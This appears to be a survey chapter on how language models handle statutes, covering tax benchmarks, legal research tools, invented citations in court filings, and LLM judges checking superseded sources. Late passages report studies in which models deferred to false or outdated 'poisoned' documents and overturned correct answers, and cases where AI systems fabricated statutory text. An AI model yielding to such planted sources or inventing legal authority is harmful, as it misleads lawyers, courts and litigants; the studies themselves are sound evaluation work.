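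The hand-made translation helped most models because people had already worked out how the sections fit together. For Alice and Bob, a model would only have to record that they are married and filing jointly, along with their birth dates, income and tax year. The solver would then apply the $12,000 rule and skip the additions for age. Recording the facts mostly means imitating examples, which may be why DeepSeek-V3 did much better at it than DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length.

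The third method had two other advantages, though. The models also received worked examples, and the experiment does not separate their effect from that of the translated statutes. SARA's correct answers also come from the same hand-made rules, so a system that uses those rules necessarily shares the answer key's interpretation of each section.

Better models gain less from the solver. Kordjamshidi and colleagues found that the solver, using the hand-made rules, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on tax amounts by 72 percentage points but GPT-5.1's by only one. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. On the yes-or-no claims, all 12 models did better without the solver.

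### DeonticBench

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 6,232 tasks covering SARA's tax cases, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. When a model uses the solver, it has to translate the rules itself for every case. The main results are for a set of hard cases, including 35 tax calculations. The table shows the percentage of these calculations that some of the models got right.

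| Model | Direct | Program | Program, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 29.5 | 45.8 | 26.6 |
| o3 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7 | 27.6 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.1 | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Writing a program helped the newer OpenAI models and hurt the others. Many of these scores have margins of error of around 15 points, so only the larger gaps are informative. Examples lowered most scores on these tax problems but greatly improved results on baggage fees, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6% when it answered directly and 86% when it wrote programs after seeing examples.

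The choice of hard cases also puts programs at a disadvantage. Dou and colleagues had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two programs for every task, and considered a case hard if any of the six programs failed on it. People then removed the ambiguous cases. The scores therefore don't show how the two methods compare on ordinary cases.

On the tax cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 always got wrong, about half of the errors in programs written without examples came from misrecorded facts, such as a person's filing status. Another 35% came from applying the wrong rule. In housing law, where statutes differ from state to state, applying the wrong rule caused more than 90% of errors.

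A program can also reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) found an example among DeonticBench's reference programs. A taxpayer, Alice, supports her father, Bob. Section 151 exempts $2,000 for the taxpayer and $2,000 for each dependent, so Alice's exemptions total $4,000. The program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, which also gives $4,000. Dou and colleagues kept programs that ran and produced the right answer, and people inspected only a sample, so an error like this could easily go unnoticed.

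### A label that leads nowhere

Cross-references cause a problem when a model translates a law one clause at a time. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had models including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 translate part of an Australian telecommunications code into logical rules. One clause lets a company close a customer's complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with clause 8.2.1(c), (d) or (e).

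The models created a label meaning "has complied with clause 8.2.1(c)" and made it one of the conditions for closing a complaint. But they did not use the label when they translated clause 8.2.1(c), so no rule established when a company had complied, and the condition could never be true. Under the translated rules, a company that had done everything the clause required would still need the customer's consent.

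The same thing could happen to the Storage Act. A model might translate section 4 as a limit on any "listed substance" but call the same chemicals "scheduled materials" in section 2 of the Materials Act. Each rule would look right by itself, but the storage limit would apply to nothing. Horner and colleagues found this inconsistency in ordinary terms too, such as several labels for a complaint that the company can resolve within 15 days.

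Translating all the clauses in one prompt did not solve the problem. Giving the models a list of the labels they had already used led them to reuse more labels, but often in the wrong places. Horner and colleagues suggest a separate repair stage after the translation. Software could at least flag every condition that no rule or recorded fact can satisfy, though someone would still have to supply the missing link. The test covered only 22 short passages, and the models tested are now old.

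People also find it hard to agree on such translations. Horner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules matched in meaning, but this rose to between 26% and 53% after the coders agreed on a common set of terms.

### When Congress amends a translated statute

A hand-made translation is correct only for the version of the statute it was made from. In July 2025, Congress raised the $12,000 in section 63(c)(7) to $15,750 for tax years beginning after 2024. A program with the old rule would still run, but its answer for 2025 would be outdated. If a programmer replaced the old figure with the new one, the program would make a newer-version error for 2018, subtracting $31,500 from Alice and Bob's income and reporting $184,850. The program needs both figures, each with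 the tax years it applies to.

An amendment that depends on a new kind of fact would take more work. If Congress made a deduction depend on a taxpayer's occupation, for example, the program would need a new rule and a standard way to record occupations. The translated cases that serve as examples might need revising too. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder can translate only four or five pages of law a day.

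Kordjamshidi and colleagues imitated amendments by changing figures in SARA's statutes and updating the Prolog rules to match. Their results on tax amounts only partly support their conclusion that the solver copes better with change than direct answering does. When they changed the figures in both the statutes and the cases, average accuracy across the 12 models fell by about nine points for direct answers and three with the solver. When they changed only the statutes, it fell by about two points for direct answers and three with the solver. Because the Prolog rules were always up to date, the experiment does not show what happens when those rules lag behind the law.

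Ordinary tax software has the same maintenance problem. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of one open-source program failed to update it correctly for new legislation. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write code for three calculations under the 2021 rules. When GPT-4 also had the 2020 code, its top-ranked attempts were between 48% and 100% accurate. In one example, a faulty update scored 0.972 for similarity and a correct one 0.977, so similarity was as poor a guide to correctness here as it was for consolidated texts.

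DeonticBench avoids outdated code by having the model translate the current rules into code for each new case. No one has to maintain the code, but the model can make a new translation error each time.

### The newest models

By late 2026, even small models could do most of SARA's calculations without a solver. Xiao and Cai tested three on 96 of the tax questions. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 91 right, Gemma 4 31B got 88 and GPT-6 Luna got 87. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because an answer could be off by about 10% and still count as right. Nobody appears to have published SARA results for the largest GPT-6 models, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

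The scoring program that comes with LegalBench, a collection of legal tests that includes SARA, at first accepted only eight or nine of each model's answers. It deleted decimal points, so it treated $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. LegalBench also supplies only extracts from the statutes for SARA's yes-or-no claims. Xiao and Cai found that one extract lacked the tax rates needed for the answer, so a wrong answer to that question would not show that the model had misread the law.

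The same models did less well on RuleArena Tax, a set of 300 tax returns in which the result on one line feeds into later ones. GPT-6 Luna got 261 right, Claude Haiku 5.5 got 224 and Gemma 4 31B got 220. These are the scores after Xiao and Cai corrected 27 of the reference answers. The program that generated those answers had not applied an instruction to enter zero whenever a subtraction gave a negative number.

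Some of the progress on SARA may come from memorisation, since the cases have been online for years. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested whether models could pick out the original wording of a case from slightly altered copies. They estimate that Gemini 3 Pro had memorised at least 90% of the material, compared with about 25% for GPT-4o. When they changed the figures in both the statutes and the cases, Gemini 3 Pro's direct accuracy on tax amounts fell from 81% to 73%, and GPT-5.1's from 82% to 66%.

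A wrong figure from an earlier step can still mislead a capable model. Xiao and Cai gave their three models 69 bankruptcy problems about how much of a couple's property creditors could take, with several exemptions applying and some sharing limits. All three solved every problem when given only the rules and facts. When the prompt also included a benchmark's figures for the earlier steps, some of which were wrong for these cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved only 50 problems, while Gemma 4 31B solved 65 and GPT-6 Luna solved 66.

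## Legal research tools and court filings

Every year, about six lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend some six months reading state codes to compare the unemployment insurance laws of all 50 states. They record the differences in a 200-page set of tables. Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large commercial legal databases, now advertise AI tools that produce 50-state surveys in minutes. Unlike the models in the tax tests, these tools have to find the relevant sections themselves. The department's tables offer a way to check their answers.

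In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned the 2023 edition of the tables into LaborBench, a set of 3,700 questions such as whether people in a given state can have state income tax withheld from their benefits. They tested five models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with ordinary retrieval from a collection of state law. The best, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got 68% right. In one error about the definition of an employer, it gave the Colorado threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks. The two texts are almost identical, and both cover a business that has a worker on 20 days of the year, each in a different week.

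### Surveying the law of 50 states

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw AI, Lexis+ AI and the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), a research system, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench. The comparison is not independent, because Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, had helped develop STARA, and he and Hariri had built LaborBench.

STARA first splits a state's code into provisions and records where each one sits in the hierarchy. It then attaches to each provision the text above it in the hierarchy, the definitions of its terms and its cross-references. The fragment of the Brazilian constitution about "religious entities and temples of any cult" would thus come with the lines that show it concerns taxes. A keyword filter then removes provisions on other subjects, and a language model checks each remaining one for relevance. STARA therefore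 processes far more text than ordinary retrieval supplies. One question about all 50 states takes about 3.3 hours, or 50 minutes with four tasks running at once.

The table's second column of figures shows the share of a system's "yes" answers that were right, and the third shows the share of rules in the answer key that the system found. The figures for standard retrieval come from the earlier test.

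| System | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | Rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

(The paper's abstract gives 70% for standard retrieval.) The reported error counts imply that "yes" was the right answer to only about 40% to 45% of the questions, so a tool that always answered "no" would have been about as accurate as Westlaw AI. Afane and colleagues also report that both commercial tools had lower F1 scores than a baseline that always answers "yes", but they give two scores for that baseline, 0.67 and 0.73. If "yes" was right that often, the baseline would score only 0.57 to 0.62, slightly below Westlaw AI's 0.64.

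Of the two commercial tools, Westlaw AI answered "yes" too often, with 596 apparent false positives, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the rules. One question was whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits. Westlaw AI wrongly answered "yes" for 20 states, citing in some answers a law that allows deductions for child support and in others a law on recovering overpaid unemployment benefits. These provisions are misattributed, because neither law allows deductions for overpaid food stamps. STARA made a similar mistake for Michigan, where it treated a power to share information about food stamps as a power to deduct overpayments.

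Some of the errors may be due to how the tools accept questions. Westlaw AI limits questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that came with each one. When they asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all states at once, it changed its answers to 12 of 24 questions about who is excluded from unemployment insurance, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

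The comparison also does not show how much STARA's annotations contributed, since STARA differs from standard retrieval in two other ways, its filter and the amount of text it reads.

### Gaps in the official tables

When Afane and colleagues checked STARA's 181 apparent false positives against the state codes, they found that STARA was correct in 135 cases and the Department of Labor had missed the rule. The department listed ten states with laws that let unemployed people start a business while drawing benefits. STARA found nine of them and five more: California, Maryland, Minnesota, Vermont and Washington. For Michigan, the department had missed a rule on nine of the 31 questions.

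Many of the gaps were in rules on when a state may let someone keep overpaid benefits. Afane and colleagues suggest that the lawyers missed some rules because states use different terms for the same idea, or put the relevant words in a definition or a cross-reference. Even a table that experts spent six months compiling can miss linked provisions, and researchers who treat it as perfect will penalise a system for finding provisions that the experts missed.

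STARA's corrected score of 92% is not comparable with the commercial tools' scores, because the researchers rechecked only STARA's answers in full. They did check all three systems on three types of question. Of the apparent false positives there, 7 of 9 were correct for STARA, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI, so full corrections would probably not change the ranking. The 92% may also be slightly too high, because nobody rechecked the cases in which STARA and the department agreed that a state had no such rule. If both missed a rule, STARA's answer still counts as correct.

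STARA missed 69 rules that the department had listed, 24 of them on two questions. The keyword filter sometimes removed provisions with unusual wording before they reached the language model. In other cases, the rule was in a regulation, and STARA searched only statutes.

### Expired rules in an up-to-date code

Many of STARA's remaining errors came from rules that are still printed in the code but apply only to past periods. When asked how states calculate weekly benefits, STARA gave a method that Michigan uses only for benefit years that began before October 2000 and one that Indiana uses for claims filed before July 2012.

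The current text of section 1423 of Vermont's unemployment law contains two tests for extended benefits. One paragraph covers benefit years that began between January 1988 and March 1993, and requires claimants to have earned at least 1.5 times their wages in their best quarter. The next gives a different test for later years, based on 40 times the weekly benefit. A date filter that selects the right version of section 1423 would still retrieve both tests, so the model would have to read the dates in the text to avoid an outdated-version error.

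Afane and colleagues attribute some of these errors to the questions, which did not specify whether expired rules counted. That is a fair defence of STARA's score, but a research tool needs to exclude expired rules by default, because someone who loses a job today and asks how a state calculates benefits would not think to exclude rules for claims from 2012.

### How often models invent citations

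Early tests of AI legal research mostly concerned court decisions. The two best-known results are from 2024. According to Demir's summary, *Large Legal Fictions* found an error rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models, and *Hallucination-Free?* found rates of 17% to 33% for commercial research tools. The first study asked about US federal court cases, and its rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*.

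These rates include much more than invented citations. Some questions in the test of commercial tools had a false premise. One asked for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels. Another asked what the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten had contributed to the law, and any contribution the tool described counted as an error. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the study of commercial tools "old and outdated".

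A later study, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), found that the rate of invented citations had fallen sharply and then risen again. The researchers gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in two databases. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if its name and reference did not match. For example, a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" counts as invented because that reference belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

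About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were invented, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o version (mid-2024) and 6.57% from GPT-5.1. The models averaged about 11 citations per document. If errors were independent, about half of documents with 11 citations would contain at least one invented citation at the 6.57% rate, and about one in eight would at the 1.23% rate. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower both proportions.

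The increase does not necessarily mean that GPT-5.1 knows less case law, because newer models cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark decisions, and the median case they cited had more than 500 citations by other courts, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o version. The increase also looks larger because GPT-5.1 is compared with the best of the seven earlier models rather than a typical one. However, the count leaves out real cases that do not support the claims they are cited for, so the true error rate is higher.

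The study covers no statutes and no model newer than GPT-5.1. For statutes, the best recent evidence is the Thai benchmark, in which two newer models almost never invented a section.

### When the right authority is missing

A research tool often has to choose from search results that do not contain the right authority. When Demir tested this situation, most chatbot-type models usually chose a wrong description of a case instead of "none of these".

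Demir also tested four *decision models*, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. This lets a user decide how likely "none of these" has to be before the system abstains. Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, chose a wrong description in 30% of the passages with no right answer, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the chatbot-type models. But Jev also abstained in 26% of the passages that did have a right answer, compared with 4% for Gemini.

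Jev was more cautious than Gemini, but not better at identifying when the answer was missing. When Demir adjusted the decision models to match Gemini's rate of unnecessary abstention, the best of them identified 58% of the passages with no right answer, compared with 62% for Gemini. The format does not guarantee caution, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions still chose a wrong description 61% of the time, only slightly less often than the ordinary GPT-6 Luna.

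Using two models together worked better. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider, a cheap decision model from Perplexity, agreed with it, and sent all other passages to a person. This reduced wrong citations from 18.4% of all passages to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, in which the right description was available but a person still had to look, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Demir scores this trade-off with a simple formula:

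cost = *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

Here *k* is the harm of a wrong citation relative to an unnecessary review. The total harm is 18.4*k* + 3.0 without the second model and 9.4*k* + 12.7 with it, so the second model reduces harm if *k* is more than about 1.1. Demir knows of no measurement of *k*, but it is probably much higher than that, because a wrong citation in a court filing can lead to a fine, while an unnecessary review takes a few minutes.

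The same arrangement might help with statutes, but the test does not show that. Demir's wrong options came from other cases and shared little wording with the description they replaced. An outdated version of a section may look almost the same as the right one, so two models could more easily agree on it.

### Legislation in court filings

The scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from an AI system. It also includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged. According to Demir, the database listed 2,203 matters by 19 October 2026, of which 1,264 were from 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it does not support.

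Most of these incidents concern case law. Charlotin labels each entry in his database by the type of material involved, using "Legal Norm" for legislation and other rules. No total for that label appears to have been published, but small samples suggest that it is uncommon. Of the 50 newest entries in early May 2026, 47 were labeled for case law and only one for a legal norm. The share was higher in a sample of 18 consecutive entries from a year earlier, where four involved a legal norm.

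These counts can't be used to calculate an error rate for AI models, because they include only mistakes that someone noticed and a court discussed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The number of incidents could rise because models make more mistakes, more people use them, or judges check more carefully. The mix of errors is probably unrepresentative too, since invented citations are easy to detect but were rare in the Colombian test.

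The database also includes cases involving commercial tools. In a California case from May 2025, lawyers who had cited an invented case told the court they had used Lexis+ AI, and that its maker advertised "hallucination-free legal citations". In another case, lawyers used Google Gemini and two legal research products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, to outline a brief. After a court-appointed official questioned two of the citations, the lawyers filed a corrected brief that still contained six AI errors, and their firms had to pay $31,100. These accounts do not always make clear which product caused which error.

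Some of the incidents involve invented legislation. In May 2025, Israeli prosecutors opposed the return of a seized phone by citing a statutory definition of an "institutional computer". The judge searched legal databases and the internet, found no such provision and concluded that AI had created it. According to Charlotin's summary, the judge called the error a disgrace and granted part of the phone owner's request. In November 2025, a lawyer in Canada relied on a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act". Charlotin records that the tribunal found no such act exists.

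A false quotation from a real rule is harder to detect. *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), a High Court judgment in London, concerned a routine application to replace an insolvency practitioner. The law firm Pinsent Masons had drafted an order that would also release the outgoing practitioner from the role. Nelsons' *Cork v Smith* explains that administrators have an express statutory route to a discharge but liquidators do not. The court therefore asked for the legal basis. The firm replied on 30 March 2026 with what it presented as the text of rule 12.37(5) of the Insolvency Rules.

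Rule 12.37 does govern such applications, but an AI system had made up the quoted text. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026), a junior lawyer had asked the system what the provisions said instead of reading them, and had ignored its warning to check the answer. When the court questioned the text, the firm described it in a second letter as a "summary conclusion". The judge wrote that the first letter had raised concern about "a cavalier attitude" to accuracy and that the second had made this worse. Clarkslegal's *Litigation and artificial intelligence where are we now* reports that the firm referred itself to the solicitors' regulator, and that the judge publicly admonished it but did not start contempt proceedings.

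Language models can also change a rule's meaning when they translate it. A Quebec landlord living in Mexico used ChatGPT to translate articles of the province's Civil Code. According to Charlotin, the translation completely changed their meaning and led him to believe that the tenant's lease renewal was suspended. The tribunal refused to let him repossess the property but accepted that he had sincerely believed the translation.

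There appears to be no documented case of someone citing a repealed or outdated provision in a court filing because of AI, but it may have happened. A judge who notices an outdated section may not suspect AI, because lawyers and judges made the same mistake long before chatbots, as in the SC Freiburg case.

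## Checking citations against an incomplete record of amendments

Confirming that a cited provision exists doesn't show whether its wording is current. Suppose a model tells the business licensed in July that it may keep its 40 kg, and quotes the old section 4 of the Storage Act, which set a limit of 50 kg. Fully checking that citation takes five steps, and a plain database lookup can do only some of them.

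| Step | What a lookup can do | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The provision exists | Find section 4 in a list of the Act's sections | Working out which law a vague citation means |
| The quotation matches | Compare the words with the stored text | Deciding whether a paraphrase is fair |
| The version governed on the relevant date | Find the version in force on a given date | Choosing the date and applying transitional provisions |
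| The model read the linked provisions | List the references in section 4 and see whether the prompt contained their text | Spotting references without a section number, and deciding which ones matter |
| The text supports the claim | Very little | Almost everything |

The order of these steps matters because a checker that went from the quotation to the claim, without confirming that the quoted version applied, would approve the citation in the example. Section 4 exists, the quotation matches a real version of it, and that version supports the answer. The citation fails only because the 50 kg limit no longer covered businesses licensed after June.

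Checking whether a provision exists takes little effort, and it helps more in some legal systems than in others. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) compared answers about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, with answers about Saudi Arabia's equivalent. The three models tested (Nemotron, GPT-OSS and Gemini) had fabrication rates of 0% to 8% for the GDPR and 38% to 53% for the Saudi law. Asking in Arabic instead of English made little difference, so the likely cause of the gap is that the models were trained on far less text about Saudi law.

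Comparing quotations with the stored text would have caught the made-up wording of rule 12.37(5) in the London insolvency case. This check is only as reliable as the stored text, which may contain consolidation errors. If the database also holds past versions, software can compare the quotation with each of them, and a match with only the 50 kg version would show that the model had used that version.

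A lookup needs a record of what each amendment changed and when to find the version in force on a given date. If the record lacks the amendment of 1 July, the lookup returns 50 kg as current law. A developer might therefore add an LLM judge, a second model that checks the answer before the user sees it, hoping it will use the documents to detect amendments missing from the record.

### A test with internet standards

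*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Unnati Shah, Samruddhi Kakade and Aum Patel, 2026) tested whether judges do notice, using 48 internet standards that later ones had replaced. The standards are RFCs ("Requests for Comments"), a series from the Internet Engineering Task Force. The series' publisher keeps an index of which RFC replaced which, so the researchers could take the correct answers from the index and delete entries to imitate an incomplete record.

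A replaced RFC is like a repealed statute. It stays available, reads as well as before, and was correct until a later document made it outdated on a known date. The closest legal parallel is China's Civil Code, which replaced whole statutes. An ordinary amendment keeps the same section number, whereas a new RFC gets a new one. The test also has no partial amendments, chains of amendments, transitional provisions or cross-references, and the judges saw titles, dates and abstracts instead of full documents. The test also deleted entries at random, while a real record is more likely to have gaps in particular places, such as the most recent amendments.

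One question asks which document specified "Mobile Networks Considerations for IPv6 Deployment" on 1 October 2026. The wrong answer cites RFC 6312, from July 2011, which RFC 6342 replaced a month later. Each wrong answer comes with three correct ones as controls. In this case, the first cites RFC 6342, and the second cites RFC 6312 for a date before RFC 6342 existed. The third cites an unrelated RFC that is still in force because a newer one has updated it but not replaced it.

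The controls help identify judges that take shortcuts. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 replaced citations, but it also objected to 43 of the 48 citations that were correct on their date. It was mostly objecting to old documents. The researchers also counted a catch only if the judge gave replacement as the reason. In the pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to all 24 wrong answers when it saw only the citation, but it gave the right reason for only 11.

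### What the judges missed

With a correct record, the four judges in the main test each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 replaced citations. A lookup in the same record would have caught all 48, so the judges added nothing for this kind of error.

Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the entries in the record, which left 24 replaced RFCs wrongly listed as "in force". The judge could still see both the old RFC and its replacement, but the researchers had removed any sentence that mentioned the replacement, so the judge had to infer it. Each cell in the table gives the number of these 24 citations that the judge caught, followed by the number of false alarms on the 48 RFCs that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

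| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Same record, as an unverified note | Same record, with a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 18 / 4 | 22 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 24 / 10 | 23 / 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 | 9 / 4 | 11 / 5 | 17 / 9 | 17 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 1 |

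Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. In nearly all of the misses, the judge passed the answer without comment. A second random choice of deleted entries gave a similar result, with Gemini falling from 22 to 4 and Claude from 19 to 12. The two sets overlap, so the finding rests on 36 different replacements, which are enough to show the drop but too few to rank the judges.

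The wording "no replacement recorded" was accurate but hardly helped. Calling the record an unverified note, or warning that it omitted some replacements, restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but few for Gemma. The improvement was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5 but not for Claude, which had lost only eight catches.

The false alarms also came back. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing one against the other. They may be right, but some increase was to be expected. The incomplete record marks a replaced RFC whose entry is missing as "in force", just as it marks an RFC that really is in force. A judge can tell the two apart only from the texts, so if it gives the record less weight, it will repeat some of the mistakes it makes when working from the texts.

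The reply format may partly explain why the judges did not report conflicts between the record and the evidence. In a later run that gave them this option, Gemini reported a conflict for 14 of the 24 citations, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. A developer who uses Gemini could send those conflicts to a person, but this would help little with the other three models.

A simpler arrangement, which nobody appears to have tried, might catch more replaced citations. Software would first look up the citation and reject it if the record lists a replacement. Otherwise the judge would read the two texts without seeing the record. Going by the published counts, with half of the entries missing, Gemini and GPT-5.5 would each have caught 47 of the 48 replaced citations this way, compared with 25 and 33 when they saw the record. Claude would have gone from 33 to 41 and Gemma from 23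 to 37. The arrangement would also have produced the six to nine false alarms in the "texts only" column.

### How much would carry over to statutes

The judges seem to have treated similarity between two RFCs as evidence that one replaced the other. When the old and new RFCs had nearly the same title, each judge identified at least 29 of 33 replacements from the texts alone. When the titles differed, GPT-5.5 identified 13 of 15 and Gemma identified only 2. All the false alarms involved RFCs with nearly identical titles. A replacement RFC usually repeats much of the old abstract too.

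An amending act rarely resembles the section it changes. The line "for '50 kg' substitute '30 kg'" shares almost no wording with section 4, so a judge given only the old section and the amending act might miss the connection. It would probably do better with both versions of section 4, but that requires someone to have already consolidated the text, in which case the record probably includes the amendment.

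Shah and colleagues first tried the test on real rules, 111 documents about rooftop solar power in India, but the attempt failed. No official record of the amendments existed, so an AI system extracted one. Two of the researchers checked 34 links in that record and found that five involved no change. The record also lacked three of the 14 replaced clauses used in the final test. The answer key was even less reliable. People who reviewed 60 of the cases disagreed with its outcome on 18. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions from the scores. The attempt suggests that building a reliable record may be harder than checking citations against one.

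None of the four judges belongs to the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 families, and newer models may handle gaps in the amendment record better. The test is easy to repeat because it needs only about 1,200 model calls and the researchers published their software.

### False sources and outdated ones

Shah and colleagues report that *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta et al., 2026) found a similar problem in other legal settings. Models trusted false legal sources too readily when these looked authoritative, and larger models appeared more susceptible. Those sources contained false statements, whereas the RFC record could mislead the judges just by leaving something out.

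A genuine source can also be out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed, 100 of them in law. They gave models an outdated document on questions that the models had answered correctly without one. In one experiment, this overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Knowing the subject well gave little protection. GPT-5.5 had answered 83 medical questions correctly, but got 74 of them wrong when given an outdated document.

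Fifty of the changes had a clear date on which the old rule stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, once with a question dated before the change and once with one dated after it. The dates alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt stated when the old rule had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

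A retrieval system should therefore supply each version's end date along with its text. But the RFC test shows that this is risky, because a model that follows an explicit statement about validity will also follow a wrong one. Even a correct end date can mislead unless the system also supplies any transitional provision, such as the one that protects the business licensed in May.

### Whether a judge shares the bias it checks for

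Cymbler and colleagues avoided an LLM judge for their French tax questions because it might share the other models' bias towards current law. They make the same criticism of the German study, although Prior and colleagues found that their judge agreed well with a legal expert (a kappa of 0.75).

Other studies also found agreement between model judges and experts. In *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal consultations in Chinese, 92.7% of DeepSeek-R1's grades matched those of legal experts, and the two experts agreed with each other on 95.3%. Agreement was weaker in *AppellateGen* (2026), where the model judge's scores on 50 appeal cases correlated at 0.45 to 0.77 with those of four experts, and its kappa for predicted outcomes was 0.45.

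Two studies, by contrast, found that LLM judges' scores differed from people's. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three LLM judges and three people grade answers about human-rights cases. The LLM judges agreed with one another much more than the people did on how comprehensive the answers were (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is complete agreement), but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human scores (0.16 to 0.33). This is consistent with a shared bias among the LLM judges, although the people agreed so little that their average is also a poor standard of comparison. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on an exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. In the written test, human examiners gave every model zero points for its use of legal provisions, while a GPT-4o judge rated that use highly.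 The examiners did praise the models' style, which may have misled the judge.

Much of the disagreement probably stems from whether the judge has a reference answer. The judge in the German study had one that explained which version applied and why, so it mainly had to compare two texts. A judge that checks a new answer for a real user has no reference answer and may rely on what it learned in training, so the objection by Cymbler and colleagues is much stronger in that case. High agreement in a study that supplies reference answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge can be trusted without them.

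Agreement between a model judge and humans also depends on which humans are chosen. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with scores from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. In law, the experts would also need to look up the history of each provision. A lawyer who relies on memory may use the same wrong version of a provision as the model, and the two would then agree even though both were wrong.

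### Fixed procedures instead of a model's judgment

De Martim would take most of these decisions away from the model. In his June 2026 critique of legal search, he argues that fixed procedures should settle where a provision sits in a statute, which version applied on a given date, and which official act its wording comes from. The model would only interpret the user's question and write up the result.

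He sets out four design principles. The database should store statutes, articles and paragraphs as linked objects instead of labeled passages of text. Each amendment or binding ruling should have its own entry, with its date, authority and the provisions it affects. The database should keep the date of legal effect separate from the date of recording. The model should be able to use only a fixed set of operations, such as "find the version valid on this date" or "list the acts that changed this article".

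The central operation can be written as a function:

statesAt(*r*, *T*, *c*)

The function returns the versions of provision *r* that are valid on date *T* in legal context *c*. For the question about the right to housing in 1999, the model would identify article 6 of the Brazilian constitution as *r* and the year as *T*. The function would return the list of social rights as it stood then, without housing, and a further operation would find the amendment that added housing in 2000. If no version was in force on the date, the system should report that and not substitute the nearest one. The context *c* is meant for differences between courts, jurisdictions and procedures. It might also be able to hold the date of a warehouse licence, if someone entered the transitional provision in that form.

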